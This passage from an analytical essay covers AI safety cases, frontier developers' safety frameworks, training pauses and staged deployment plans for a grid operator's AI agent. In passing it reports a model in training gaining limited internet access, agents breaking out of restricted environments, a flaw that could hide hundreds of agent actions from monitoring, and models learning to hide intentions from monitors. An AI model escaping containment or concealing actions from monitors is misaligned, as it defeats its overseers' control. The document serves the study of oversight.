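The operator will have proofs about some parts of the system, test results for others and some months of experience. It needs a way to decide whether together they show that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

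A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Suppose the operator claims that its agent can arrange deliveries without causing any harm that staff could not put right within a day:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open confidential files | A proof about the permission check, and a program that tries forbidden requests | Somebody copies a drawing into an ordinary folder |
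| It cannot send commands to the grid | No connection exists, and expert testers could not make one | New software opens a connection |
| It gives a wrong date in fewer than 1% of emails | 300 clean trials | New suppliers write differently |
| Staff can correct a wrong date within a day | Experience from the pilot | The staff who know how to do it leave |

The last column is as useful as the evidence, because it shows the operator what to monitor and where to place its triggers.

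Every claim in this argument has to be true. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent. Adding a claim therefore weakens the argument, unlike adding a safety measure, which improves protection even if only slightly. The operator also needs to show that the four claims are enough. For example, they don't cover an agent that offends a supplier so badly that the supplier cancels a contract, and testing the four claims would not reveal this omission.

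A manager can approve a safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case was once evidence that the people who made it understood the system. That evidence is now weaker because organisations are under pressure to decide faster, and because AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands them. A good safety case is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding.

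Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that they understand four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why that is the right decision to be considering. For each, they should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. A test might ask them to defend the case without help from AI, or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works inside may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something they do not understand, they have to learn it, rely on someone they have good reason to trust, or refuse to decide.

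Four people tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model, but found serious objections they could not answer. They then narrowed the agent's job, added controls and changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and evidence. This is encouraging, because they responded to a weak argument by proposing a smaller step instead of writing more persuasively. But Barrett and colleagues have not tried their tests of managers' understanding on anyone, so they don't know whether a manager who passes would make better decisions.

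They also considered the case where people can foresee only the next step. People may then have to choose a step they can recover from, and it must leave them able to find the one after it. This supports putting limits first, even when nobody can yet write a convincing argument about the final use. The grid operator faces a further difficulty because, according to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers do not currently offer customers safety cases to build on.

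### Frameworks and pauses in practice

The large developers already have written plans that are adaptive pathways in outline, with a model's capability as the signal to act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these plans set conditions for halting development or deployment, and typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, the company must also have safeguards during development.

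OpenAI acted on this trigger on 7 August 2026, when it decided that its new model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all Astra's work with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to its announcement, a limited set of organisations received the model first, other customers would follow within days, and the public version would refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks. Restricting the dangerous capability fits the order well. The staged release was a much weaker measure, because a stage lasting only days cannot reveal faults that take longer to appear.

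A company can also change its triggers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its explanation concerned what happens when one developer pauses for safety while others carry on. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful developer could leave the least careful one in front. But a voluntary trigger gives little protection if a company can drop it under competitive pressure before it is needed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, just after a model had come close to the framework's highest threshold. The new version may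 be stricter, but outsiders cannot treat the old thresholds as fixed.

Both companies have nevertheless paused. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Help Net Security describes a useful rule from that period, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

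In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

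According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would set thresholds for evaluation awareness that block a run, and keep records that agents cannot alter. The programs that score a model in training would not have access to its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide bad intentions from the monitors. These are sensible ways to keep one failure from disabling several measures, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

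OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company had by then removed internet access from training and used teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A single flaw that hides actions from a monitor is the kind of shared cause that makes several layers of safety measures fail together.

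By November, OpenAI had extended its approach beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. While a model is in research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the world, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A later report by IT之家 describes a central control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds.

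This is close to the order proposed here, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fail to advance. The weak point is the growing reliance on alignment. Conditions are most novel after release, and Dung and Mai found that nearly every alignment technique is vulnerable to bad generalisation in such conditions. OpenAI can make each increase in access small and reversible, although it cannot isolate a product from its customers.

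Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend the delay of its next model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not given a measure of whether its safety progress is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. WPXI reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could restore the trigger that his company gave up and also apply it to competitors.

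OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal at about the same time, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. They suggested adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the company's figures. These faults would make perplexity a poor basis for the limits, and the proposal leaves open how they would be enforced.

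In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei assumes good operations and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable. The objection applies to any staged plan, because a schedule of careful steps is useful only if people can survive getting the next step wrong.

### A sequence for the grid agent

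The operator can now write a pathway for each job. The numbers below are examples, and a real operator would choose them according to the harm it can tolerate. In every job, the agent returns to stage 1 when the underlying model changes to a new version.

For the generator settings, the first measure is proof. Before stage 1, engineers use it to verify the program that checks proposals and the backup that takes over when a proposal fails.

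| Stage | Step forward when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent controls a simulated grid | The check blocks all of 3,000 planted violations, and the backup copes with every storm on record | The check misses a violation: suspend the trial and repair the check |
| 2. It makes proposals from live data, but the existing solver controls the grid | A year has passed, with at least ten days when demand fell sharply at noon | The check passes a proposal that engineers judge dangerous: return to stage 1 |
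| 3. It controls one generator | Three months have passed, and engineers can explain every time the backup took over | A limit is broken on the real grid: return to stage 2 |
| 4. It controls several generators | No further step | A limit is broken, or a neighbouring operator starts using an AI agent: return to stage 2 |

If a reading falls outside the range the proof covers, the backup takes over immediately and keeps control until the reading returns to that range. Nobody has to decide whether the situation is dangerous. The year at stage 2 is expensive, but a shorter trial could miss a whole season.

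The engineers can prove that the control software meets some requirements, but they discover others only by probing. The agent writes the program on a computer with no connection to the grid.

| Stage | Step forward when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes a program and a proof | An independent checker accepts the proof that the program respects the limit R and the one-second deadline | The checker rejects the proof: the agent revises the program |
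| 2. Engineers run the program in a simulator | It handles 300 varied faults safely, including sensors that disagree and messages that arrive twice | It handles one badly: write a new requirement and return to stage 1 |
| 3. The program controls one generator, with the old program ready to take over | Three months have passed without an unexplained takeover | An assumption in the proof turns out to be false: restore the old program and return to stage 1 |
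| 4. The program controls the other generators, one at a time | Each has run for a month without an unexplained takeover | Somebody changes the program or replaces the sensors: return to stage 1 |

The agent's reliability matters less here because only a fixed program, which people can examine, goes into service. The operator also uses each failure in the simulator to improve the specification for the next program.

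For the correspondence, the operator first removes access to confidential files and the control network, then relies on review and gradual expansion.

| Stage | Step forward when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent drafts replies to archived messages | Reviewers find no serious error in 300 drafts and catch at least 80% of planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer than 80%: retrain them and repeat the stage |
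| 2. It arranges deliveries with 50 suppliers | Reviewers find no serious error in 375 emails | Reviewers find a serious error: correct the cause and restart the count |
| 3. It arranges deliveries with 500 suppliers | No further step without a new safety case | Reviewers find 10 errors in a month's sample of 500: return to stage 2 |

Stage 2 needs 375 clean emails instead of 300 to support the same 1 per cent bound, because reviewers catch only 80 per cent of errors. If the agent sends confidential information at any stage, the operator suspends it and looks for the gap in its limits. Meanwhile, staff who can still write to suppliers themselves take over.

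The agent never progresses to sending the network drawings, however many emails it handles without a mistake, because even one mistake with the drawings would be permanent. Engineers continue to send them, which takes a few minutes per request.
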